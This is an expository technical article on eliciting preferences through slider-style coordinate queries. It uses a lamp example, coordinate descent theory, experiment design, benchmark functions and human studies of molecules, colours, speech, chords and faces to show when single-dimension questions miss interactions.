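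To go further, a system has to assume something about which preferences are possible. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) note the extreme case of a person who is indifferent between all options and so could have made any choices. They rule out such indifference by requiring that, whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options close to the two for which the preference is strict. Under this and some technical conditions, the preferences that fit the person's pairwise choices approach the true preference as the set of choices grows.

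Coordinate queries have no such guarantee, since even infinitely many exact answers cannot distinguish the first two people in the table. Morris and Ui's *Best response equivalence* studies the same kind of ambiguity in game theory, where different payoffs can lead to the same best responses. If one player controlled the brightness and another the warmth, and both received the person's utility as their payoff, each answer to a coordinate query would be a best response.

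Adding oblique queries removes much of this ambiguity. For a quadratic utility, the settings that a person likes equally well form an ellipse around the favourite. When the person picks the best point on a line, that line is tangent to the ellipse through the point. If the system had the tangent at every point, it could trace all the ellipses and rank every pair of settings. The same holds for other smooth utilities if the settings at least as good as any given one always form a rounded region without dents. Coordinate queries locate only the points where the tangent is horizontal or vertical.

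*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that a learner given random pairwise comparisons can efficiently learn to predict further comparisons, but for many data distributions it cannot recover the weights of the utility, even without noise. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can recover the weights efficiently. Good predictions on familiar questions are therefore weak evidence that a model has the right trade-offs.

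In the projective method, the Gaussian process prior determines whatever the answers don't. The utilities of (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8) have a prior correlation of 0.01 with a length scale of 0.2 and 0.49 with a length scale of 0.5, so the same answers can lead to different predictions. The prior mean of zero also affects how settings are ranked. In the earlier example with one answer and one rival, the model gave the chosen setting a utility of 0.35 and the rival −0.35. A setting far from both keeps a utility of 0, so the model ranks it between them, although the person has expressed no such preference.

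The prior also determines how much each dimension matters in the model. The first two people in the table give the same answers along the coordinate lines, so the system builds the same model of both. Suppose it has asked about brightness at warmth 0.4 and about warmth at brightness 0.6. With a single length scale for both dimensions, the expected utilities on the oblique line from (0, 0) are then symmetric about 0.5. This matches the person who answers 0.5, but the model cannot predict the other person's answer of 0.44.

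### Preferences with all else equal

Computer scientists have met similar limits in a model of preferences that uses no numbers. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) introduces conditional preference networks. For each variable, the network records its parents, which are the other variables that affect the person's preference over its values. A table ranks the variable's values for every combination of the parents' values, with everything else equal. In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup, so soup is the parent of wine.

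A coordinate answer gives only the top entry of one such ranking, and the rest of the ranking can change while the top entry stays the same. Someone might always want brightness 0.6, but prefer too dim to too bright when the light is warm, and too bright to too dim when it is cool. Coordinate queries would show no interaction between brightness and warmth, although the person's ranking of brightness values depends on warmth.

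Full rankings can also leave trade-offs undetermined. If a person prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂ whatever the value of the other variable, the network does not determine whether a₁b₂ is better than a₂b₁. The first two people in the table differ on this comparison. The diner's network does rank all four meals, from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white. Fish with red ranks above vegetable with red because the diner always prefers fish soup, and vegetable with red ranks above vegetable with white because of the wine table. As with the quadratic utility, the dependence between the variables determines the trade-off.

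If the network has no cycles, it also lets the system find the best outcome quickly, by setting each variable to its best value after setting its parents. The diner then needs to answer only two questions. This method doesn't work for interacting sliders. On the lamp, the same mixed derivative f₁₂ appears in both slopes, so if the best brightness depends on warmth near the favourite, the best warmth also depends on brightness, and neither can be set first. The wine may also slightly change how good each soup is without changing which of the two is better, but a similar effect between continuous sliders moves the best point.

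Boutilier and colleagues show that a network with such cycles may be consistent with some ranking or with none. No ranking fits, for example, if the person wants A to match B but wants B to differ from A. The equivalent conflict cannot occur in a quadratic preference. If the best brightness rises with warmth, the best warmth also rises with brightness, because the two slopes always have the same sign.

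Pairs that differ in one variable are enough to determine a whole network. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, use them to find the parents by asking about the same variable in different contexts. When every variable has two values and at most one parent, their method works as follows:

1. Ask which value of the variable is better when all other variables have their first value, and again when they all have their second.
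2. If the preference stays the same, the variable has no parent.
3. If it changes, switch only half of the other variables and ask again, which shows which half contains the parent. Keep halving until one variable is left.

For n variables and e dependencies, this search takes at most 2n + e log₂ n comparisons. With 16 variables and 15 dependencies, that is at most 92 comparisons, out of 524,288 possible pairs. A system could use the same search on sliders by asking for the best brightness with all other settings low, and then with all of them high.

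The short search assumes that there is at most one parent. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone prefers a red shirt if their jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white shirt if they differ. The answer is red whether both garments are black or both are white, so the first step would miss both parents. Alanazi and colleagues instead test enough contexts to cover every combination of values of any k variables, where k is the largest number of parents allowed. The number of contexts grows exponentially with k, and with no limit on the number of parents the worst case requires all 524,288 pairs. Interactions between sliders can also cancel. If raising the warmth increases the best brightness by 0.3 and raising the contrast reduces it by 0.3, the answer is the same with both low as with both high.

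## How questions along single dimensions miss interactions

A system that asks only coordinate queries can stop at a lamp setting even when the person would prefer another. It stops at a coordinatewise optimum, a configuration that no change to a single dimension can improve. If each dimension has one best value and the dimensions don't interact, the only coordinatewise optimum is the person's favourite. If they do interact, there may be many other coordinatewise optima, or the search may approach the favourite very slowly. The calculations below for the lamp and the test functions do not come from the published papers.

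### One question per setting

A person might like a lamp best at brightness 0.6 and warmth 0.4, and care equally about both settings. Suppose their best brightness rises by 0.8 for each unit of warmth, and their best warmth by 0.8 for each unit of brightness. They would then choose brightness 0.92 when warmth is fixed at 0.8, and warmth 0.08 when brightness is fixed at 0.2. Someone whose favourite is brightness 0.92 and warmth 0.08, with no interaction between the settings, would give the same two answers, so the system can't tell from them whether the settings interact. If it combined the answers, it would set the lamp to (0.92, 0.08), which loses the first person ten times as much utility as leaving both sliders in the middle. Repeating the questions at the same fixed values would not help.

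Mikkola and colleagues began their simulations with queries of this kind, but their Gaussian process does not combine the answers this way. It raises the expected utility around the two configurations the person chose, (0.92, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.08). If the next query asks about warmth at brightness 0.92, the person chooses 0.66 instead of 0.08, which reveals the interaction. The problem is therefore most serious for a system that resets all other settings to a default before each question or stops after one round.

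### Slow zigzags

Now suppose each query starts from the previous answer. The same person starts at warmth 0.9 and chooses brightness 1.0, then warmth 0.72, brightness 0.86 and warmth 0.60. The lamp's settings zigzag towards the favourite in smaller and smaller steps.

For a quadratic utility with matrix A, the strength of the interaction is

ρ = |A₁₂| / √(A₁₁A₂₂),

which is 0 without interaction and approaches 1 as the interaction gets stronger. An error in warmth causes an error A₁₂/A₁₁ times as large in the brightness answer, apart from the sign, which in turn causes an error A₁₂/A₂₂ times as large in the next warmth answer. One cycle of two exact answers therefore multiplies the error by ρ². Reducing it tenfold takes 6 cycles, or 12 questions, at ρ = 0.8 and 23 cycles, or 46 questions, at ρ = 0.95.

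A real person may stop long before that, because each answer recovers only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the utility still missing. This fraction is 36% at ρ = 0.8 and just under 10% at ρ = 0.95. Suppose ρ is 0.95, the lamp is at (1.0, 0.78), and the person does not notice brightness errors below 0.05. The warmth is already the best for this brightness, and the best brightness for this warmth is 0.96, too close to 1.0 for the person to notice the difference. Both sliders therefore seem right, although the brightness is 0.4 above the person's favourite. The missing utility is about six times the smallest loss the person can notice, so they would probably see the difference if the system showed them the favourite next to the current setting.

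Scatter in the person's answers adds to the problem. If the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the settings keep varying around the favourite with a standard deviation of 0.05/√(1 − ρ²), which is 0.08 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.16 at ρ = 0.95.

A good model can shorten the zigzag. The first four exact answers in the example give two points on the line of best brightness and two on the line of best warmth, and the favourite is where these lines cross. But the squared exponential kernel does not assume that the lines are straight. The two brightness answers also come from warmths only 0.18 apart, so with a scatter of 0.05, the estimate of the 0.8 slope would have a standard error of 0.39.

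### A sharp ridge

The zigzag does eventually reach the favourite, but with some preferences the search stops completely. Suppose another person mainly wants brightness x and warmth y to match, and cares a little about their sum:

f(x, y) = −|x − y| − 0.2|x + y − 1|.

The favourite is (0.5, 0.5), with a utility of 0. At (0.2, 0.2) the utility is −0.12. Raising the brightness to 0.3 improves the second term by 0.02 but lowers the first by 0.1, so the utility falls to −0.2. The same happens with warmth, and at every other point with x = y, so all these points are coordinatewise optima. Wherever the search starts, the first answer moves the settings onto the ridge x = y, and later answers about a single coordinate leave them there. If the first question is about brightness, the starting warmth alone determines the result.

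A single oblique query solves the problem. With direction (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), the utility along the line is −0.2|2α − 1|, so the person chooses α = 0.5.

The method is still impractical if the ridge is slightly rounded, as it may be in real preferences. Replacing |x − y| with √((x − y)² + 0.01²) lets the lamp's settings move, but each answer shifts a slider by only about 0.004, which nobody would notice. Getting from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) would take around 150 questions.

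### Two favourites

Suppose a person assigns a utility of 10 to a dim, warm light and 12 to a bright, cool one, but only 2 to a dim, cool light or a bright, warm one. Starting from the dim, warm light, changing either setting alone lowers the utility by 8, so a search along one setting at a time stays there and misses the better light.

The result also depends on the order of the questions. If the system asks about brightness first, a search that starts at dim and cool ends at bright and cool, while one that starts at bright and warm ends at dim and warm. A coordinate query can move from one peak to another only if both lie on the same line, and these two peaks differ in both settings.

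The molecule problem may have a similar shape. When Mikkola and colleagues refined the experts' chosen positions by computer, they found two types of structure with similarly low energies. This finding is about energy and does not show that any expert's utility had two peaks.

### When coordinate questions are enough

The theorem that Mikkola and colleagues cite in favour of coordinate descent comes from Spall's *Cyclic Seesaw Process for Optimization and Identification* (2012). Spall studies methods that divide the unknowns into groups and optimize one group at a time, holding the rest at their most recent values. With coordinate queries, each group is a single dimension. The theorem's main requirement is that at every configuration except the best, changing some single dimension brings an improvement, so there can be no other coordinatewise optimum.

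Pseudoconvexity and a continuous gradient guarantee that any point short of the optimum can be improved by changing a single dimension. For a utility, the corresponding condition means that utility starts to rise as soon as one moves from any worse configuration straight towards the favourite. When the utility is smooth, this initial rise is the sum of the contributions from the separate dimensions, so at least one contribution must be positive, and moving that slider alone in the same direction also raises utility.

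The lamp examples break different conditions:

- **One question per setting:** the references do not follow the most recent values.
- **Zigzag:** the utility meets every condition, but the theorem doesn't say how many questions the search will take.
- **Ridge:** the kink at x = y breaks the smoothness condition, so a rise along the diagonal does not imply a rise along either axis.
- **Two favourites:** on the way from one to the other, utility first falls.

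The theorem still holds if each answer achieves only a fixed share, such as a tenth, of the improvement available on its line, as long as no answer makes things worse. But a person with response scatter will sometimes pick a slightly worse point. Preferential coordinate descent also uses the model's best guess as its reference, which can be worse than the last answer if the model is wrong. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that the method works, but does not strictly cover it.

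The function does not have to be completely smooth. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give a theorem, based on a 2001 paper by Paul Tseng, for convex functions made up of a smooth joint part plus one-variable terms that may have kinks. Under the theorem's conditions, if cyclic coordinate steps converge, they converge to a point that no single step can improve, and for functions of this form that point is a global optimum. A sudden dislike of any brightness above 0.6 would therefore not make the search stop short of the best lamp setting. The theorem does not cover the ridge, because its kink, |x − y|, involves both settings.

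Searching one coordinate at a time also reduces computation. Zhan (2024) takes this approach in Bayesian optimization of measured quantities over many dimensions. The method estimates how much changing each coordinate alone could improve on the best configuration so far, picks the coordinate with the highest estimate, and covers all of them over time. A rule like this can still get stuck on a ridge once the model predicts that no single-coordinate change will help.

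### One factor at a time

Scientists have argued for a century about the same question, whether to vary one factor at a time or several together. Frey (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, quotes the agricultural scientist E. J. Russell, who wrote in 1926 that "only one question should be asked at a time". The statistician Ronald Fisher argued instead for factorial designs, which vary several factors in the same experiment.

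Fisher's designs make better use of each measurement. With three factors at two levels each, a full factorial design measures all eight combinations. It estimates each factor's effect as the difference between two averages of four measurements, which has a standard error 0.71 times that of a single measurement. The difference between two single measurements has a standard error 1.41 times that of one. A full factorial design also finds the best of the four lights in the example with two favourites, because it tries them all. But six settings at two levels have 64 combinations, and 20 settings have more than a million.

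Fractional designs save work by measuring only some combinations. One standard design, an orthogonal array, covers seven factors in eight measurements. Changing each factor once from a baseline takes just as many, but the array's estimates of the effects have a quarter of the variance. However, some effects in the array cannot be distinguished from interactions. In the array that Frey shows, an interaction between the last two factors looks exactly like an effect of the first.

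An adaptive one-at-a-time plan starts at a baseline, changes one factor, keeps the change if the result improves, and goes on to the next factor. This is close to coordinate descent with projective queries, except that the experimenter measures the result and usually tries only one alternative per factor.

Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, compared this plan with orthogonal arrays. They collected 66 measured responses from 27 published engineering experiments that had tested every combination of settings. They then simulated both plans 1,000 times on each response, with the same number of measurements and different amounts of random error. The table gives the average improvement over the average response, as a percentage of the largest possible improvement, with the adaptive plan first and the orthogonal array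 second.

| Share of variation due to interactions | No error | Error half as large as the factor effects | Error as large as the factor effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| 10 to 25% | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| 25 to 50% | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Above 50% | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

Surprisingly, the adaptive plan outperforms orthogonal arrays by the most when interactions are strongest. Orthogonal arrays do better when interactions are weak and the error is large, since they average over more measurements.

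In one of the experiments, for example, engineers sprayed a coating onto metal and wanted it to have as few pores as possible. They varied the fuel mixture, gas flow, detonation rate and distance. With the best mixture and distance, a faster detonation rate raised the porosity from 2.17% to 4.57% at high gas flow, but lowered it from 2.13% to 1.02% at low flow. The faster rate was worse on average over all 16 combinations, so the orthogonal array always led to the slower rate and never to the best coating. The adaptive plan led to the best coating in some runs, depending on the order in which the factors were changed, and achieved 90% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 75% for the array.

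The adaptive plan missed the best coating in other runs because it stopped after changing each factor about once. Although the factors interact strongly, a single change can improve each of the other 15 combinations in the published measurements, so further rounds would always have ended at the best one, at 1.02%.

Frey and Hungjen Wang explained the pattern in 2006 with a mathematical model, which Frey's slides summarise. They assume that a response is a sum of main effects, two-factor interactions and random error, all normally distributed around zero. Let σ_M, σ_I and σ_E be their standard deviations and n the number of factors. The chance that the first change leaves its factor at the level its main effect favours is

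½ + (1/π) arcsin( σ_M / √(σ_M² + (n − 1)σ_I² + ½σ_E²) ),

and the chance that the first two factors end up at levels where their interaction helps is

½ + (1/π) arctan( σ_I / √(σ_M² + (n − 2)σ_I² + ½σ_E²) ).

With seven factors, no error and interactions half as large as main effects, the two chances are 72% and 60%. Choosing levels at random would give 50% for both. The adaptive plan benefits from interactions without estimating them, because it tests each change with the levels kept from earlier steps. Frey and Wang also prove that later pairs of factors have at least as good a chance as the first.

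This is good evidence that coordinate questions can work despite many interactions. But the 2003 comparison used at most six factors, and Frey and colleagues advise against applying its numerical results to larger systems. The alternative it tested was also the smallest suitable orthogonal array, which cannot separate main effects from interactions. A larger factorial design could separate them and might have found better settings.

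A practical argument also favors the adaptive plan. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1947 that factorial designs take measurements in regions that may be of no interest. Frey describes a farm-equipment company that never finished more than half of its planned experiments, in part because an early one had already found a good enough solution. Someone adjusting a lamp is also likely to stop once the light is good enough, and each answer along a coordinate gives them a setting they can use at once.

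### What the benchmark functions test

In simulations by Mikkola and colleagues, coordinate descent did best on three of four test functions. If those functions contain no interactions, this result is little evidence of how well coordinate descent handles them.

The Levy function contains none. The formula given by NiaPy, a Python library of optimization methods and test problems, first rescales each variable to wᵢ = 1 + (xᵢ − 1)/4. The function is then

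sin²(πw₁) + Σ (wᵢ − 1)²(1 + 10 sin²(πwᵢ + 1)) + (w_D − 1)²(1 + sin²(2πw_D)),

where the sum runs over all variables but the last. Every term involves a single variable, so the function is separable, and the best value of every xᵢ is 1 whatever the others are. Apart from the small added error, the ten initial coordinate answers in each run therefore already contained the complete solution.

The Ackley function is not a sum of one-variable terms. With its usual constants, the formula in NiaPy is

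−20 exp(−0.2 √(mean of xᵢ²)) − exp(mean of cos 2πxᵢ) + 20 + e.

But setting xᵢ to 0 makes both exponentials as large as that variable can make them, so the best value of each variable is always 0. The variables again don't interact, and 20 exact coordinate answers are enough.

The camel function, (4 − 2.1x² + x⁴/3)x² + xy + (4y² − 4)y², does have an interaction, because the term xy gives the best y the opposite sign to x. Still, four exact answers along single coordinates come within about 0.01 of one of the two equally good minima from almost any starting point, because each answer finds the best point on its whole line.

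| Function | Dimensions | Does the best value of one dimension depend on the others? | Exact coordinate answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 2 | Yes, through one term | At most 4, to within about 0.01 |
| Hartmann | 6 | Yes, where its four dips overlap | Depends on the start |
| Levy | 10 | No | 10 |
| Ackley | 20 | No | 20 |

Hartmann is therefore the only one of the four functions where interactions could cause serious trouble. It is a sum of four bell-shaped dips aligned with the axes, so it resembles the lamp with two favourites more than the ridge. Coordinate descent did best on Hartmann too, which is some evidence that the method can handle several peaks. None of the four functions has a long, narrow ridge.

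The Rosenbrock function, which Koyama and colleagues used to compare planes with sliders, would be a harder test. Its standard two-dimensional version is 100(y − x²)² + (1 − x)². Near the minimum, ρ² is 0.9975, and coordinate descent takes about 920 cycles to reduce the error tenfold.

Coordinate descent lost only on the Ackley function, and Mikkola and colleagues attribute this to the missing directions between the axes. The most obvious reading of that explanation, that coordinate queries missed interactions, can't be right because the function has none.

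A more likely cause is the shape of the function far from its minimum. The Virtual Library of Simulation Experiments' *Ackley Function* page describes a nearly flat outer region with a large hole at the centre. At a typical random point in the usual 20-dimensional domain, the function value is about 21. Moving one variable to 0 lowers it by only about 0.1. Moving the variable to 1 gives a value just 0.00014 higher than moving it to 0, because the cosine is the same at every whole number. Even moving it to 9 gives a value only 0.011 higher. If the added error had a standard deviation of 0.01 (an assumed figure), a simulated user could easily have chosen a setting as far from the best one as 9.

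Mikkola and colleagues' explanation may still be partly right. An oblique line through the central hole shows a drop of around 20, too large for a small error to hide. Oblique queries could therefore have helped by giving a clearer signal, even though there was no interaction to find. But expected improvement also chooses its references differently from coordinate descent, which could explain the result just as well. One could test this directly by running expected improvement on Ackley with only coordinate queries, as in the molecule experiment, and comparing it with the oblique version.

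### A simple test for an interaction

The system tests for an interaction by having the person pick the best brightness once in cool light and once in warm light, then checking whether the two answers differ by more than repeated answers to the same question usually do.

With a scatter of 0.05, the difference between two single answers has a standard error of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07. The person in the first example shifts their brightness by 0.4 when the warmth changes by 0.5, which is more than five standard errors, so one answer at each warmth is enough. The system needs eight answers at each warmth for a shift of 0.05 to equal two standard errors. Even then, the measured shift would be less than two standard errors about half the time, and the system would need about 16 answers at each warmth to detect it in 80% of cases.

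Such small interactions hardly matter for finding the favourite. If the best brightness shifts by 0.05 between the two ends of the warmth slider, and warmth depends on brightness equally weakly, one cycle of coordinate descent reduces the error to 0.25% of its original size. A couple of questions can reveal the interactions that are large enough to slow down the search.

A third question at a middle warmth helps identify the kind of interaction. If the answer is about halfway between the other two, the best brightness probably changes gradually, as in the zigzag and the ridge. If the answer is close to one of them, the person may have two separate favourites.

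Asking about each dimension twice, once with all the others low and once with all the others high, takes 12 questions for six dimensions, half the number in the molecule experiment, and 40 for 20 dimensions. However, opposite interactions can cancel each other out. In 1973, the statistician Cuthbert Daniel proposed an approach to experiments that also takes few measurements. He noted that one-at-a-time experiments are efficient when random error is small but can give biased results, usually because of interactions between two factors. He therefore added a few measurements, first to separate the main effects from the interactions and then to estimate each interaction.

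### What the remedies cost

**Fresh references** are the simplest remedy because they need no new type of question. They are enough when the only problem is that the system asked about each setting once. In the ridge example, asking for the best brightness at warmths of 0.2 and 0.8 gives the answers 0.2 and 0.8. The system can infer the ridge from these answers, but not where on it the favourite lies.

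**Oblique queries** can then follow the ridge, in a direction estimated from earlier answers. In the zigzag example, the lamp was at (1.0, 0.72) after two answers and at (0.856, 0.605) after four. The line through these two points passes through the favourite, so a fifth question along it would finish the search. With coordinate queries, it takes 12 questions to reduce the error tenfold. When answers scatter, the direction is more reliable if it comes from references that are far apart.

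Even a random direction helps when there are only two settings. If the utility is quadratic and the answers are exact, asking for the best point on a random line through the current settings typically multiplies the error by 1/(1 + √(1 − ρ²)), where the error is the square root of the shortfall from the maximum utility. The table shows how many questions it takes to reduce the error tenfold.

| Interaction strength ρ | Coordinate queries | Random oblique queries |
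|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 46 | 9 |

Random lines do better than lines along single dimensions once ρ exceeds about 0.54. This advantage may not hold in high dimensions, where a random line is rarely close to the right direction. Kirschner and colleagues prove the same local guarantee for random coordinate directions as for fully random ones. On the sharp ridge, only about one random direction in eight improves the setting.

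Oblique queries also take more effort to answer. If brightness and warmth interact in the same way for many people, the system could instead redefine the sliders so that one changes both together.

Planes let the person search two directions at once. On the lamp, one plane covers every possible setting, so a single answer solves the problems of the zigzag, the ridge and the two favourites. Koyama and colleagues, whose users needed about 15 seconds per plane, decided against giving the person two sliders because people would have to make small, alternating adjustments at the end. The person would then be doing the same zigzag that the system does with single lines. With more than two dimensions, a plane shows only what happens within it, so a second favourite elsewhere stays hidden.

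Restarts are the most general remedy for separate peaks. In the example with two favourites, half of the four possible starting lights lead to the better one, so three random restarts find it 87.5% of the time and four find it 94%. Each restart takes two coordinate questions, and the person must also compare the results, because answers on different lines do not show which peak is higher. Three restarts therefore take six questions and up to two comparisons. Restarts help little with the ridge, where every start leads to a different stopping point and almost none reaches the favourite.

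## How people answer such questions

A simulated user always has a utility function because the experimenter wrote one, but a real person may misjudge what they see or have no favourite at all. Experiments with people show how much of the theory still holds when this happens.

### Placing a molecule on copper

Mikkola and colleagues tried their method on three people, who placed a molecule of camphor on a flat copper surface. How organic molecules settle on a surface affects coatings, solar cells and electronic devices, but simulating every possible pose takes too much computing time. The method was meant to use a scientist's intuition to find a promising pose, which a simulation could then refine.

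Each session had 24 coordinate queries about the molecule's three position settings and three angles. The first six covered each dimension once, with the same reference values for every user. After that, the method chose the dimension by expected improvement and held the other five at the model's best guess or at random values. The three users were a PhD student in materials science, an experienced materials researcher and a person with no expertise. A bot gave random answers for comparison.

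Mikkola and colleagues then computed the energy of each user's preferred pose in electronvolts (eV). A lower energy means a more stable pose. They also used a quantum-mechanical simulation to move the molecule to the nearest energy minimum, a process called relaxation, and counted the steps this took.

| User | Other dimensions held at | Energy before relaxation | Energy after relaxation | Steps |
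|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Random values | −0.454 | −1.023 | 62 |
| Expert 1 | Best guess | −0.371 | −1.029 | 39 |
| Expert 2 | Random values | −0.611 | −1.007 | 37 |
| Expert 2 | Best guess | −0.564 | −1.030 | 45 |
| Non-expert | Random values | −0.481 | −0.771 | 32 |
| Non-expert | Best guess | −0.511 | −0.762 | 56 |
| Bot | Highest expected improvement | −0.365 | −0.643 | 70 |
| Bot | Highest expected improvement | −0.612 | −0.753 | 63 |
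| Bot | Highest expected improvement | 2.231 | −0.959 | 127 |
| Bot | Highest expected improvement | −0.216 | −0.783 | 88 |

After relaxation, the structures from all four expert runs had lower energies than those from the other six. In the experts' structures, the oxygen atom bonds strongly to the copper, while in the others, weaker forces hold the molecule.

Before relaxation, the experts had no advantage. Their average energy was −0.50 eV, the same as the non-expert's, and one of the bot's runs had the lowest energy of all. All three people placed the molecule too high above the surface, probably because height is hard to judge on a screen. The experts' answers therefore led to the region around the right energy minimum, and relaxation in the simulation then moved the molecule to that minimum.

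The non-expert's relaxed energies averaged −0.77 eV, no better than the bot's −0.78 eV. But every pose chosen by a person relaxed in fewer steps than any of the bot's, which suggests that even the non-expert avoided physically absurd poses.

If the ten runs were independent, the four expert runs would rank highest by chance once in 210 times. But the expert runs come from only two people, and two experts would be the best two of three people by chance one time in three. Mikkola and colleagues say that ten runs are too few to validate the results.

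Both experts also knew the optimal pose beforehand, so the experiment tests whether they could convey a pose they had in mind. That is useful for collecting expert knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the method helps anyone discover a good pose. The experiment had no sessions in which the experts answered pairwise comparisons or oblique queries, or placed the molecule by hand. The outcome was an energy, and nobody asked the experts whether they liked the final pose, whereas the volunteers in the exoskeleton trial compared their predicted best gait with alternatives.

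### Colours passed from person to person

Harrison and colleagues put slider questions to many more people. Their 25 experiments had 5,178 participants, including those who only rated the results. In their method, Gibbs Sampling with People, a chain starts from some configuration, and a person sets one dimension to the value they think is best. The next question starts from the resulting configuration and asks about the next dimension, and the chain keeps cycling through the dimensions this way. The method uses no Gaussian process or acquisition rule.

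This method resembles coordinate descent, but it aims to map everything that fits a description, not just the best examples. If the answers follow the softmax formula, a long chain visits each configuration with a frequency proportional to exp(f/s). Scatter in the responses helps by keeping the chain moving.

In the first study, people chose colours for eight words: chocolate, cloud, eggshell, grass, lavender, lemon, strawberry and sunset. The colours varied in hue, saturation and lightness. In one version, 53 people adjusted a slider. In another, 57 people chose between the current colour and a random variation of it. In a third, 312 people adjusted sliders, and the average of ten answers set the next colour. Each version had five chains of 30 steps per word, and a different person or group of ten answered at each step in a chain.

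Another 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched the words, on a scale from 1 to 4. The slider chains reached higher ratings than the binary choices, and reached them sooner. Slider answers take longer, but the slider chains still did clearly better when Harrison and colleagues multiplied the number of steps by the median time per answer. Changing the wording of the question or the size of the random variations did not make the binary choices do as well as the sliders.

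Averaging ten answers improved the ratings further, but took 12,000 answers instead of 1,200. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the scatter by √10, or about 3.2. For the same total time, single answers seemed to do better than averages over the first few steps, but worse later. Combining ten binary choices helped much less, since the group still only accepts or rejects one proposed colour.

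The study is good evidence that people can answer coordinate queries well. It is weaker evidence against pairwise comparison, because the binary version proposed colours at random instead of choosing informative ones. Some proposals were also poor because a lightness above 100 wrapped round to 0. From a lightness of 90, with the usual step size of 30, about 37% of proposals would land at the dark end of the scale. Harrison and colleagues expected this to do little harm because they had aimed for words with mid-range colours, but cloud and eggshell, two of the words used, are very light.

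### Joint structure in speech and chords

Each answer concerns one dimension, but a whole chain can show which values go together. In the speech study, 110 people made recorded sentences sound angry, happy or sad by adjusting seven features, such as duration, pitch and roughness. Each person completed two chains of 21 answers, with three answers per feature in each chain. Sad speech was slow with a narrow pitch range, happy speech was fast and high-pitched, and angry speech was fast and low-pitched, with a falling pitch.

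A separate group of 161 people rated the recordings for all three emotions. The intended emotion scored about 0.9 points higher than the others on a four-point scale, and nearly all of this gain came in the first cycle of seven answers.

In the sad recordings, duration and vocal roughness had a positive correlation of 0.28. For anger and happiness, the correlation was within 0.03 of zero. Pitch height and slope were positively correlated for all three emotions.

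Such correlations can be converted into the interaction strength ρ used earlier for the zigzag, though this calculation is not from the published study. For a quadratic utility of two dimensions with softmax answers, the correlation in a long chain has the same magnitude as ρ. A correlation of 0.28 would then mean that one cycle of exact answers reduces the error to 0.28², or about 8%, of its original size. An interaction this weak hardly slows coordinate queries, which is consistent with the quick rise in the ratings.

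However, the correlation pools chains from many people, so it may reflect differences between them rather than an interaction in anyone's preferences. Some people may imagine sadness as slow and hoarse, and others as neither. Each chain has only three answers per feature, so the two explanations would be hard to separate.

The chord study, in which 134 people adjusted three-note chords to sound pleasant, shows joint structure more clearly. The two dimensions were the distances of the upper notes from the lowest one, each from 0.5 to 11 semitones. The 50 chains of 40 steps produced a map with many peaks, most of them close to the whole semitones of Western tuning, although nothing in the task favoured those values. In a separate test, 168 people gave better ratings to chords from the highest peaks than to individual answers from the chains.

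One peak was the major triad, with notes 4 and 7 semitones above the lowest. Another was the same triad in a different arrangement, at 3 and 8. The map shows which distances people prefer in combination, even though nobody adjusted both at once. A list of individually popular distances would not show this. It would include 4 and 8, which together make an augmented triad, a chord Western listeners usually find less pleasant.

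The chains made large jumps between peaks, whereas the search with two favourite lamp settings got stuck on one. One reason may be that attractive chords are linked by changes to a single note, while the two favourite lamp settings had only bad settings between them. For example, moving from 4 and 7 to 3 and 7 gives a minor triad, and another single change leads to 3 and 8. Mapping the two dimensions took 2,000 answers, far more than one person would give to choose a photo filter.

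### Faces

The last study had ten dimensions. Harrison and colleagues used StyleGAN, a neural network that generates pictures of faces, and took the ten directions in its internal settings that accounted for most of the variation. Moving a slider along one direction could change several visible features at once. In the United States, 293 people adjusted faces to look attractive, fun, intelligent, serious, trustworthy or youthful, and the researchers averaged five answers at each step.

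One cycle of ten steps produced most of the improvement, according to 179 raters. Trustworthiness was the hardest to capture. Using the most common answer instead of the average didn't help, probably because the answers on most sliders clustered around one point. In a follow-up on attractiveness, directions 71 to 80 worked poorly because moving along them barely changed the picture.

The faces reflect both the participants' stereotypes and the pictures StyleGAN was trained on. StyleGAN's faces of women looked younger on average than its faces of men, so a search for a youthful face could drift towards women even if no participant preferred women's faces. Harrison and colleagues warn against reading the results as facts about intelligence or trustworthiness.

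Only the colour study compared sliders with another kind of question. The speech, chord and face studies show that coordinate answers can produce results that other people recognise, but not that they are more efficient than other methods.

### Where the slider starts and ends

People may not move a slider far enough from where it starts. Koyama and colleagues therefore started each slider at a random position, and Harrison and colleagues randomly reversed which end stood for high values. These precautions keep the starting point from biasing answers towards the same setting every time, but they do not measure its effect.

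A random start does not completely remove the bias either. Suppose a person moves only 80% of the way from the starting position to their favourite. If their favourite is 0.9 and they start at 0.5, they stop at 0.82. With random starts, the average start is also 0.5, so the average answer is still 0.82, however often the system asks. Random starts therefore bias answers towards the middle of the line, and they also add scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

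Starting each slider at the current setting works better for finding the favourite. The same person would stop at 0.82, then 0.884, then 0.897, because the pull toward the starting point shrinks as the setting approaches the favourite. This is a case of the coordinate search theorem that holds even when each answer achieves only a fixed share of the possible improvement. The early answers would still mislead a model that treated them as exact.

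A system could measure the pull by asking the same question twice, starting once at 0.1 and once at 0.9. In this example the two answers would differ by 0.16. With a response scatter of 0.05, that difference is about 2.3 standard errors for one pair of answers and twice that for four pairs.

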